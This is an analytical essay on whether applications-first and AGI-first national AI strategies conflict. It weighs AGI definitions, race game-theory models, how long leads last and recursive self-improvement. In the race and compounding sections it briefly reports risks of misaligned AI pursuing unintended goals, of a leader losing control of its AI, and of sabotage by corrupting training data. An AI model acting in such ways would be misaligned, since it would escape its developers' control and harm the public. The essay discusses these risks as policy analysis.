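# Applications-First and AGI-First Strategies in National AI Policy: Do They Conflict?

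## What the two strategies are, and how they could conflict or help each other

National AI policy is the plans, spending and laws with which a government tries to shape how its country builds and uses artificial intelligence. Governments and their advisers disagree about what should come first. An applications-first strategy puts the use of existing AI in firms, hospitals, schools and government offices ahead of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. An AGI-first strategy puts reaching AGI first, usually with the aim of getting there before a rival country. A government with either strategy may well fund both goals, but the strategies differ in which goal it sacrifices when it cannot fully pursue both.

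Much of the debate has taken place in the United States, where people tend to describe it as a race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to reach AGI first with a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and argues for the marathon. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises the case for the sprint, which holds that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible while denying chips and technology to the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this reasoning to a belief that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. These are critics' summaries, but the argument is coherent and needs each premise. If AGI is far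 off, there is no hurry; if it arrives gradually, a rival can keep pace; and if the lead does not last, coming second is tolerable.

The size of the possible gains also favours putting AGI first. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis guesses at an effect ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He does not advocate a national sprint, though, and complains in the same essay that the race leaves too little time for safety. In favour of applications, the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that for most sectors the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than ever-larger models, and that the gains from moving first will go to the country that puts AI into its factories, transport and public services.

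A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a vast amount of data until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both need compute, the capacity of specialised chips that are mostly in data centres. Training takes an enormous amount of compute before the model has any customers, whereas inference takes a little each time someone asks a question. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that training OpenAI's model Astra took 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

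Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households, including the changes in work it needs. Those changes take the most time. A clinic can spend an afternoon buying software that writes up consultations, but it gains little until somebody has rearranged the appointments, decided who checks the notes and retrained the receptionist. An article in Asia Times calls this the last-mile problem, noting that a model that scores better on a mathematics test does not automatically make a clinic visit cheaper.

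Electricity is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and is used in most sectors. Both camps compare AI to it. Hassabis likens AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire to convey how large its effects will be. Jan Krikke, in an opinion article for Asia Times, uses electricity to argue that the value of such technologies goes to those who apply them well, not merely those who invent them. These claims are compatible, because a technology can be as important as electricity and still benefit its users more than its inventors.

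### Why AGI is an unstable goal

A policy that aims at AGI needs some way to tell when the country has reached it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic test in its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological test of whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and covers ten areas of ability, each worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

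Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so those totals are dated. Still, the economic test and the psychological test can give different results. A system might do a great deal of paid work while failing the memory tests, or pass every psychological test but change the economy slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or diffusion.

Even within Google DeepMind, "AGI" has more than one meaning. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the scale used by Legg, another co-founder. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Superintelligence goes further and far exceeds human ability in nearly all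 cognitive work. Legg would accept that a system had reached AGI once it had passed a comprehensive set of ordinary human tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings had searched for months without finding a weak point.

Hassabis sets the bar near the top of Legg's human range. In his essay, he defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He has also proposed a test that very few well-educated adults would pass. In what he calls the Einstein Test, described by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

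The forecasts differ less than the definitions do. In an interview that The Decoder covered, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in his own, stricter sense within two to three years, which Kanchwala translates as roughly 2028 or 2029; earlier in the year his range had been three to five years. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s. So Hassabis expects the harder target sooner than Legg's spacing implies.

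Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which is a reason to doubt their dates. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast stretched by the same ratio, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and 2035. The ratio may well not hold, since Todd scored much shorter forecasts. That range is wide for budgeting, but even 2035 is too soon for a government to leave AGI to the next generation.

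Some people think AGI has already been achieved. In September 2026 Huang announced that Astra was AGI. Roytburg notes that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but did not mention that benchmark in his announcement. Roytburg adds that critics pointed to Huang's financial interest in the claim. Ten days later, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported Legg's view that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

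For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on what counted as AGI, so both companies had good reason to define it precisely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. The wording in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract. By the end of 2024, the press was reporting that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, the companies made their payments independent of technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Two firms with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake gave up on the test, and a legislature would probably not find AGI easier to define.

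More evidence about what the models can do may not settle the matter either. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against six families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the family based on task performance confirmed it. Three others did not, the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the last did not allow a yes-or-no answer. One person did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the definitions themselves clearly disagree. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition can trigger or defer regulation and reorder public research priorities. In Chinese, readers dispute even whether the official term means AGI in this sense.

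None of this refutes the AGI-first strategy. A government could name the capability it cares about, such as AI that does AI research unaided, and stop using the term "AGI". But it cannot safely combine the stakes of one definition with the predicted date for another. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* describes the American goal as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power. That is much closer to superintelligence than to Legg's minimal AGI, so a country could reach minimal AGI without gaining the advantage it was racing for.

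### Where the strategies compete

The two strategies conflict most obviously over public money. A ministry with a fixed budget can spend a given sum on a supercomputer for frontier research or on helping small firms train their staff, but not on both. Krikke makes the general complaint in Asia Times that resources flow to ever-larger models, sometimes at the expense of adoption, worker training and institutional change, but he doesn't estimate how much. Private companies, however, pay for much frontier work. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $700 billion in a single year. A government can't simply redirect that money to training, so the two strategies compete directly only for what the state spends or gives away in tax relief.

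Chips and electricity are harder to share than money because their supply is harder to increase. A chip can't train a new model and run an existing one for customers at the same time. If a provider moves chips to a training run, a dentist who uses its assistant to sort appointments may find it slower or more expensive. Training and customer use also compete for electricity when a local grid has no spare capacity.

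The two strategies also compete for skilled people. An engineer who can train a frontier model could instead adapt an existing one to the needs of a hospital. OpenAI saw the problem early. In a 2019 statement that Willison quotes, the company said a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". The competition is only partial, because diffusion also needs ward managers, accountants and shop-floor supervisors who understand their own trade, and frontier laboratories are not trying to hire most of them.

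Political attention is also limited, as is the willingness to write favourable rules. A parliament that spends its session on a race to AGI has less time for the questions on which adoption depends, such as who is liable when a hospital's software makes a mistake. Rules that help one strategy can also hurt the other. Light regulation may speed up frontier development, but the Stimson Center argues that deployment at scale requires public trust, which a bad accident could destroy. Strict testing delays every application built on a new model until the tests are finished. Careful drafting can reduce these conflicts. Hassabis proposes that frontier laboratories share their models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Models below a set of regularly updated thresholds would be exempt, so a firm that adapts a small model for dentists would not be affected.

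### Where each strategy helps the other

Sales of AI applications can fund the pursuit of AGI. When a travel agency pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant, for example, part of the fee can go towards training the next model. The Daily Star reports that before OpenAI had such income, it relied on $13 billion from Microsoft, and that even this was not enough. But sales also draw engineers away from the pursuit of AGI. Which effect is larger depends on the profit left after the cost of inference.

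Using AI also reveals its faults and supplies data. Basil Halperin, an economist, told Roytburg that he had asked the model GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from one music service to another. It did the job, but Halperin had to watch over it for three hours. A test that recorded only the final result would have counted this as a success. Developers who learn of such cases can train the next model on them, if the users agree and somebody keeps a record. Deployment matters even more if AGI is defined in economic terms, as OpenAI defines it. The Daily Star doubts that anyone could measure that kind of AGI without putting it to work in the real world. If so, an AGI-first government with that definition would need a fair amount of diffusion to know whether it had reached its goal.

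AGI research can also help applications when better models make more uses possible. For example, an assistant that cannot store new memories has to relearn an office's habits every day. Staff training can't fix that, but research might. This benefit isn't guaranteed, because many uses don't need frontier models. Froman observes that industrial robots can run on smaller applications, without the huge computing resources that leading chatbots need.

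Finally, one data centre can serve both strategies. An operator might use its chips to answer customers' questions during the day and train models on the idle ones at night. Whether the two strategies compete for chips or share them therefore depends on whether there is spare capacity. Sharing works less well for large training runs, which need thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks on end, while inference can run on scattered ones.

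Building AGI and using AI may turn out to overlap. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. If they are right, learning to organise many agents in ordinary workplaces would be part of AGI research. If AGI comes instead from one much larger training run, this workplace experience would contribute less.

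### What governments write, what they fund and what companies do

To tell which strategy a country follows, we have to look separately at what its government writes, what it funds and what its companies do, because the three can differ. A government may publish a plan for one strategy but spend most of its AI budget on the other, while companies pursue projects it neither planned nor paid for.

It is easy to make the same mistakes about AI policy. A government can easily write a plan that praises both applications and AGI without choosing between them. Its budget is better evidence of its priorities, as long as one counts tax relief, cheap loans and government purchases along with grants. Companies answer to their investors and customers, and Froman attributes the American turn to consumer apps and business software to near-term profits rather than a government plan. A laboratory's promise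 to build AGI is not a national strategy unless the state adopts the goal or pays for it.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys comparing AI use in the United States and China contradict one another, depending on their criteria. A government can therefore put diffusion first in its plans and budget and still not know whether its firms use AI more than their foreign competitors do. This makes the results of an applications-first strategy hard to measure, though the problem is milder than that of defining AGI.

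### The short run and the long run

Over a year or two, the supply of chips, power and experienced engineers is close to fixed, so using more for applications leaves less for AGI research, and vice versa. Over a longer period, revenue from applications can pay for more capacity, and the two strategies can then support each other. Much of the conflict over compute is short-term in this way and would ease as countries build more capacity.

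The two strategies can conflict in the long run because some choices are hard to undo. A clinic that still keeps its records on paper, for example, can buy today's software on a ten-year contract or wait for a far better system that the supplier promises in three years. Signing the contract ties up its money in the worse system if the better one arrives on time, while waiting leaves it on paper for years if the better one is late. Even if the better system arrives on time, it may require digital records and staff who are used to working with them, which a clinic that waited would lack. A country that neglects diffusion in order to reach AGI could likewise end up with a very capable system and few institutions ready to use it.

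The forecasts matter because they indicate how much time there is for the short-run shortages to ease. A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will graduate in 2030, after the date Hassabis gives for AGI but well before the latest date Todd's rule of thumb allows. If AGI arrived by Hassabis's date, a country would have to make its choice with roughly the engineers it has now. A wrong choice might do lasting harm if AI could help build better AI, which then helped further (recursive self-improvement), because a lead of a few months might keep growing. Otherwise, a country that had spent those months on its clinics and factories might catch up at modest cost.

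## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project, and the advantage of being first

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI-first strategy to Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists ten as the most important. The first of those ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission's 12 members advise Congress on how economic dealings with China affect national security, but Congress does not have to follow their advice.

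The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multi-year contracts between federal agencies and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the higher of two priority grades for defence orders. A supplier has to fill a DX order before any other. If a factory had promised the same transformers to a hospital and to the AGI programme, the hospital would have to wait. The proposal is AGI-first in the strictest sense because it would put the AGI programme ahead of other buyers whenever supplies run short.

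The commission also set a very high target, defining AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is well beyond Legg's minimal AGI and close to what most people call superintelligence.

The commission's main reason for the proposal was that a lead in important technologies makes a country more powerful than its rivals and richer for decades. It thought this especially true where there is a first-mover advantage, a gain from being first that later arrivals cannot easily remove. The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing capacity and AI models, but that China was advancing rapidly. It made this argument about AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together, which doesn't establish that being first to AGI in particular brings such an advantage. Batteries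 fit the argument poorly, because Chinese firms dominate that industry without having invented the lithium-ion battery, and the commission itself credits their lead in energy storage largely to subsidies. All 12 members approved the report, but they voted on the whole document, so the vote doesn't show how many would have backed the AGI programme alone.

Two years later, private companies still build the country's most capable models, and the commission has turned towards data and deployment. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, mentions the 2024 definition of AGI, but its concern is that Chinese factories using AI generate data for better industrial AI. It says that even successful controls on chips for training might not prevent this. In August 2026 the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, who was also a member in 2024, called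 a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Reuters story.

In one sense, the United States already has spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project without a government programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the original project at 0.4 percent of American GDP. The same share of an economy of about $30 trillion would be $120 billion, less than a fifth of the capital spending that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned for a single year. Much of their spending serves ordinary customers, so the comparison overstates the private effort. Still, a government programme would probably contribute less through extra money than through secrecy and priority access to supplies.

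### The case for racing, premise by premise

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI*, but they carefully set out the case for one. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also assumes that a rival would be likely to misuse that advantage, for instance to spread authoritarian rule, and that some rival is already racing or likely to start, since otherwise there would be no hurry.

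Feasibility is the least disputed of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant it, even though they set the bar at matching the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the expected date has moved closer quickly since then. But feasibility supports a government race only if the government can bring the date forward, and it is unclear how far it could when private companies are already spending so much.

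### Does being first give a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The claim that the first country to have AGI would gain this advantage is far stronger than the claim that it would get rich. A country could earn enormous sums from AGI and still be unable to make China or the United States do anything.

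Hendrycks and colleagues explain how AGI might confer such an advantage, although they oppose a national sprint. If AI can do skilled work, a country with more chips has, in effect, a larger labour force. AI workers could also design weapons. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would let its owner project power widely while leaving nuclear deterrents intact. A system that located every submarine and mobile missile launcher would be worse, because its owner could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike without fear of retaliation.

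The main objection is that reaching AGI first may not give a country a large enough lead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. If no single level is decisive, being first to AGI matters much less than being far ahead, and advocates of racing have to explain how a country would get far ahead.

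There are several reasons to think this is hard. Each further gain at the frontier may take more resources than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's work or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level stops the best-resourced state hackers, and they put AI companies at level two or three. New weapons, however clever the design, take factories and time to manufacture. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

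Supporters of racing to AGI have a good reply, which is that followers catch up easily now because the leaders sell the public access to their models and guard them poorly. A government project could keep its best model secret and its buildings secure. A thief who did get a copy would still need enough chips to run it on the same scale, and in a period of very fast progress the copy would soon be out of date. This reply is stronger for a secret project than for the present industry, which needs customers. But an AGI-first government might have to give up practical uses of its best model, such as in clinics, because nobody outside the project could use it.

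### What a rival would do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. But if Americans would find Chinese domination intolerable, Chinese leaders presumably feel the same about American domination, and they would have a motive to stop the project before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues' central objection to the commission's proposal is that a rival could find and attack the project. They imagine a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals, which satellites could easily find. A worried government might begin with espionage, then have an insider corrupt the training data, then openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hiding the computers underground would add years to construction and bring the total cost to several hundred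 billion dollars. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

Sabotage would threaten applications too. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, using inspections if necessary. But a data centre shared by the two strategies would do both kinds of work, so a hospital's AI supplier could become a military target if it shared chips with an AGI project.

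The standoff might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets. If the remaining projects became hard to hack, missiles would be the only credible threat. Deterrence also works only if each side knows the other would act, and a government could misjudge this badly.

Some advocates of racing would say there is still no better option, because a government that holds back has to trust its rival to do the same, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a missile test. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that voluntary pauses are unreliable, arguing that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more optimistic about cooperation, but they also say it would need verification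 and strong penalties, and they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it.

China may not be racing at all. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Advocates of racing can answer that intentions change quickly, and that a government with capable laboratories could start a race within months of deciding to. But if China is undecided, an American crash programme might lead it to join the race.

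Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this dispute as a game between two countries, A and B. Higher numbers are better for A, and only their order is meant to matter.

| What happens | A's payoff as the racers see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

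As the racers see it, A should race whatever B does, because racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if B does. B reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because a race leaves less time for caution. An AI might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or the competition might provoke a preventive war. Advocates of racing sometimes argue that safety researchers need frontier models to study, so slower progress would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the pace, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, scientists on the original Manhattan Project worried that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set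 the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control.

In the last column, A still has a reason to race. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, but if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice for A as long as A's decision has no effect on B's. The case for restraint depends on there being such an effect. If B is certain to race when A does, A can expect 1 from racing, and holding back is better as long as the chance that B races anyway is below two in three. The payoffs are only rankings, so that fraction is not an estimate, but the calculation shows that the main question is how much one country's restraint influences the other's.

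In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the removal of safety rules to go faster, a policy that often accompanies racing. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed up innovation, so removing them may not save time. Abiri acknowledges, however, that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Findings about car exhaust standards may not apply well to a rule that makes a laboratory delay a model. It seems safer to assume that some safety rules do slow development, and to ask how much the delay matters.

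### When both sides race at a loss

A country might race even when it expects to lose by it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that are each close to deploying AGI. One becomes the leader by deploying first, and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, and π is the chance that it turns out safe. D is the damage each country suffers if AGI is unsafe, I is what the leader pays to deploy it, and S is the follower's share of the value. Tan thinks S is close to zero.

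Suppose that V is 25, π is 80 percent, D is 100, I is 10 and S is zero. The leader expects to gain 20 from the prize and lose 20 to the risk of disaster, so after subtracting I, L = −10. The follower expects nothing from the prize but bears the same risk of disaster, so F = −20. A government that believed these numbers would deploy a system even though it expected to end up worse off (L < 0), because following would be worse still (L > F).

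In this model, a bigger potential disaster doesn't make either country more careful. If D doubles to 200, L falls to −30 and F to −40, so leading is still better by 10. The disaster hits both countries whoever causes it, so its size doesn't change the gap between leading and following. With D at 100, deploying first beats following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it is only worth doing for its own sake above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 62.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5.

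Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first survives. Waiting is then worth about zero, which is better than −10, so a larger potential disaster does deter a first strike.

Distrust of the rival strengthens the incentive to race. If the leader thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe but the rival's is only 70 percent likely to be, following is now worth −30, while leading is still worth −10. The people who worry most about a disaster and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan notes that several heads of AI companies have justified their own haste in roughly this way.

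The comparison of −10 with −20 assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than either outcome. With these numbers, deploying first makes sense only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to deploy in the meantime. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. For the stage before that, Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Together, the two results suggest that agreements are much easier to reach before a race than near its end.

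Waiting can also make AGI safer. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on research. If both countries waited until that chance reached 95 percent, leading would be worth 8.75 instead of −10, and following would be worth −5 instead of −20. Both would be better off, though each would still prefer to lead.

The assumption most relevant to national policy is that the follower gets nothing. Suppose instead that the follower gets a quarter of AGI's value, because it copies the system or buys access to it. Then leading and following are both worth −15, and the reason to hurry disappears. Tan recommends creating this situation through treaties that share the winnings. Ordinary diffusion across borders might have some of the same effect without a treaty. The strength of the case for racing therefore depends heavily on how quickly others catch up.

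### How long leads last

DeepSeek R1 is the best-known case of catching up. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. OpenAI's head start lasted about four months, despite American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

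Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems also narrowed in wider comparisons, from nine to two percent in 13 months. A two percent gap on a test could still hide a large difference on problems too hard for the test to include. But by March 2026, the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project was itself reporting that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap with top Western models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

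One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This can be far cheaper than discovering how to get good answers independently. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using its models in this way. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's leaders want Congress to act against Chinese models, which is a reason for some caution about the extent it claims.

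If the finding is right, it supports both sides of the argument. A country that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the country it copies, so the American lead is safer than the small gap suggests. But the leader can't easily widen its lead while it sells access to its best models. An AGI-first government could restrict that access, but this would reduce the revenue that helps pay for the next model.

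Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The estimates cover different skills, so both can be right, and a country that cares mainly about hacking should probably use the larger one.

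Both estimates leave out unreleased models. If an American laboratory is using a system it hasn't released, the true lead is longer than three months, though it may not be if Chinese laboratories are doing the same. A secret national project would make the lead even harder to measure, both for rivals and for the country's own legislature.

A three-month lead hardly matters for most applications. A hospital can easily take longer than that to choose a supplier, and by the time its staff have learned the software, a follower's model will probably do what the leader's did when the hospital started looking. A country that wants AI mainly for its clinics and offices loses little by letting others go first, as long as it can still buy or download what they make. The lead would matter to those racing to build AGI only if a great deal could happen in three months.

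### Can a lead compound?

Recursive self-improvement is the best answer that supporters of racing have to the evidence on catching up, because it would speed up the leader's progress while everyone else continued at the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They don't assume that progress would speed up nearly that much, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think a first-mover advantage might then last for years or indefinitely.

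A three-month lead would then be worth about 30 months of ordinary progress. Suppose the leader gets its automated researchers in January and the follower gets equally good ones in April. By April the leader has done 30 months of research at the old pace, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The follower then speeds up too, so it stays three calendar months behind, and the research gap stops growing unless the leader is still accelerating. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what 30 months of progress can do, and on whether the leader can use it before April, since some of its designs will still need factories then.

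The gap could also shrink. If research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, the leader slows down first and the follower closes in. The follower might also copy the improved models or buy AI research tools from the leader's companies. And a leader that hurries may lose control of the AI it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no country has the advantage in that case.

So far the measured speed-up is much smaller than tenfold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the independent AI evaluator METR access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth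 about six months of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

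These statements can be reconciled. AI might be contributing a lot at Google DeepMind while the work gets harder, keeping overall progress steady. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the company more generously than its report did. METR's estimate deserves more weight than an interview because METR saw internal data and doesn't sell the models. But the estimate covers only one company, and tasks with clear goals are probably the easiest to speed up. The evidence supports a modest compounding effect in at least one laboratory, but it doesn't yet show a runaway lead that would justify an American Manhattan Project.

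However, a government can't simply wait for better evidence. If progress did become ten times faster, a country that began responding three months late would be behind by as much progress as used to take 30 months. The racers are right that this possibility is worth preparing for. A government could monitor the laboratories closely, protect their models from theft and reserve some compute for an emergency, all of which would cost much less than a Manhattan Project.

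### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery has obvious strategic value, and in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) the companies said that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. By their account, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing by the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

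Being first clearly helped the United States here, because its government learned of the problem before the public and could start protecting its networks. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged that the most sensitive ones move faster to the newer standards. If a hostile government had found the weaknesses first, it could have kept quiet and tried to use them. Some of that gain might have lasted, because spies can store encrypted messages until they know how to read them, and later repairs don't protect copies already made.

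But this is far from a decisive strategic advantage. Two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that any laboratory with a good enough model could have made it. If Chinese developers are three to seven months behind, they might find the same weaknesses by the summer of 2027, or sooner now that they know such weaknesses exist. Both American companies plan to finish their own switch to the newer standards in the first half of that year, so the head start may be just long enough for them.

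The case also does little to support a Manhattan Project as a method. Private companies found the weaknesses and told the government without a federal AGI programme or a DX rating. No one had to settle whether the models were AGI. A country might reasonably want frontier models for discoveries like these while doubting that AGI would let it dominate the world.

Most of the benefit now depends on diffusion. Every bank, hospital and ministry that uses the weak algorithms has to find them in its systems, replace them and check that nothing else has stopped working. Many of these systems are old, and the people who built them have often left. A country that finds the weaknesses first but replaces the algorithms slowly could be more exposed than one that learns of the weaknesses later but has the engineers to replace the algorithms quickly.

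## Electricity and other earlier technologies: did inventors or adopters gain more?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that since the first industrial revolution, spreading a technology widely has done more for a country than inventing it. In his account, one great power's economy overtakes another's by getting a general-purpose technology into most of its industries faster, wherever the technology was invented. This requires what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular trade.

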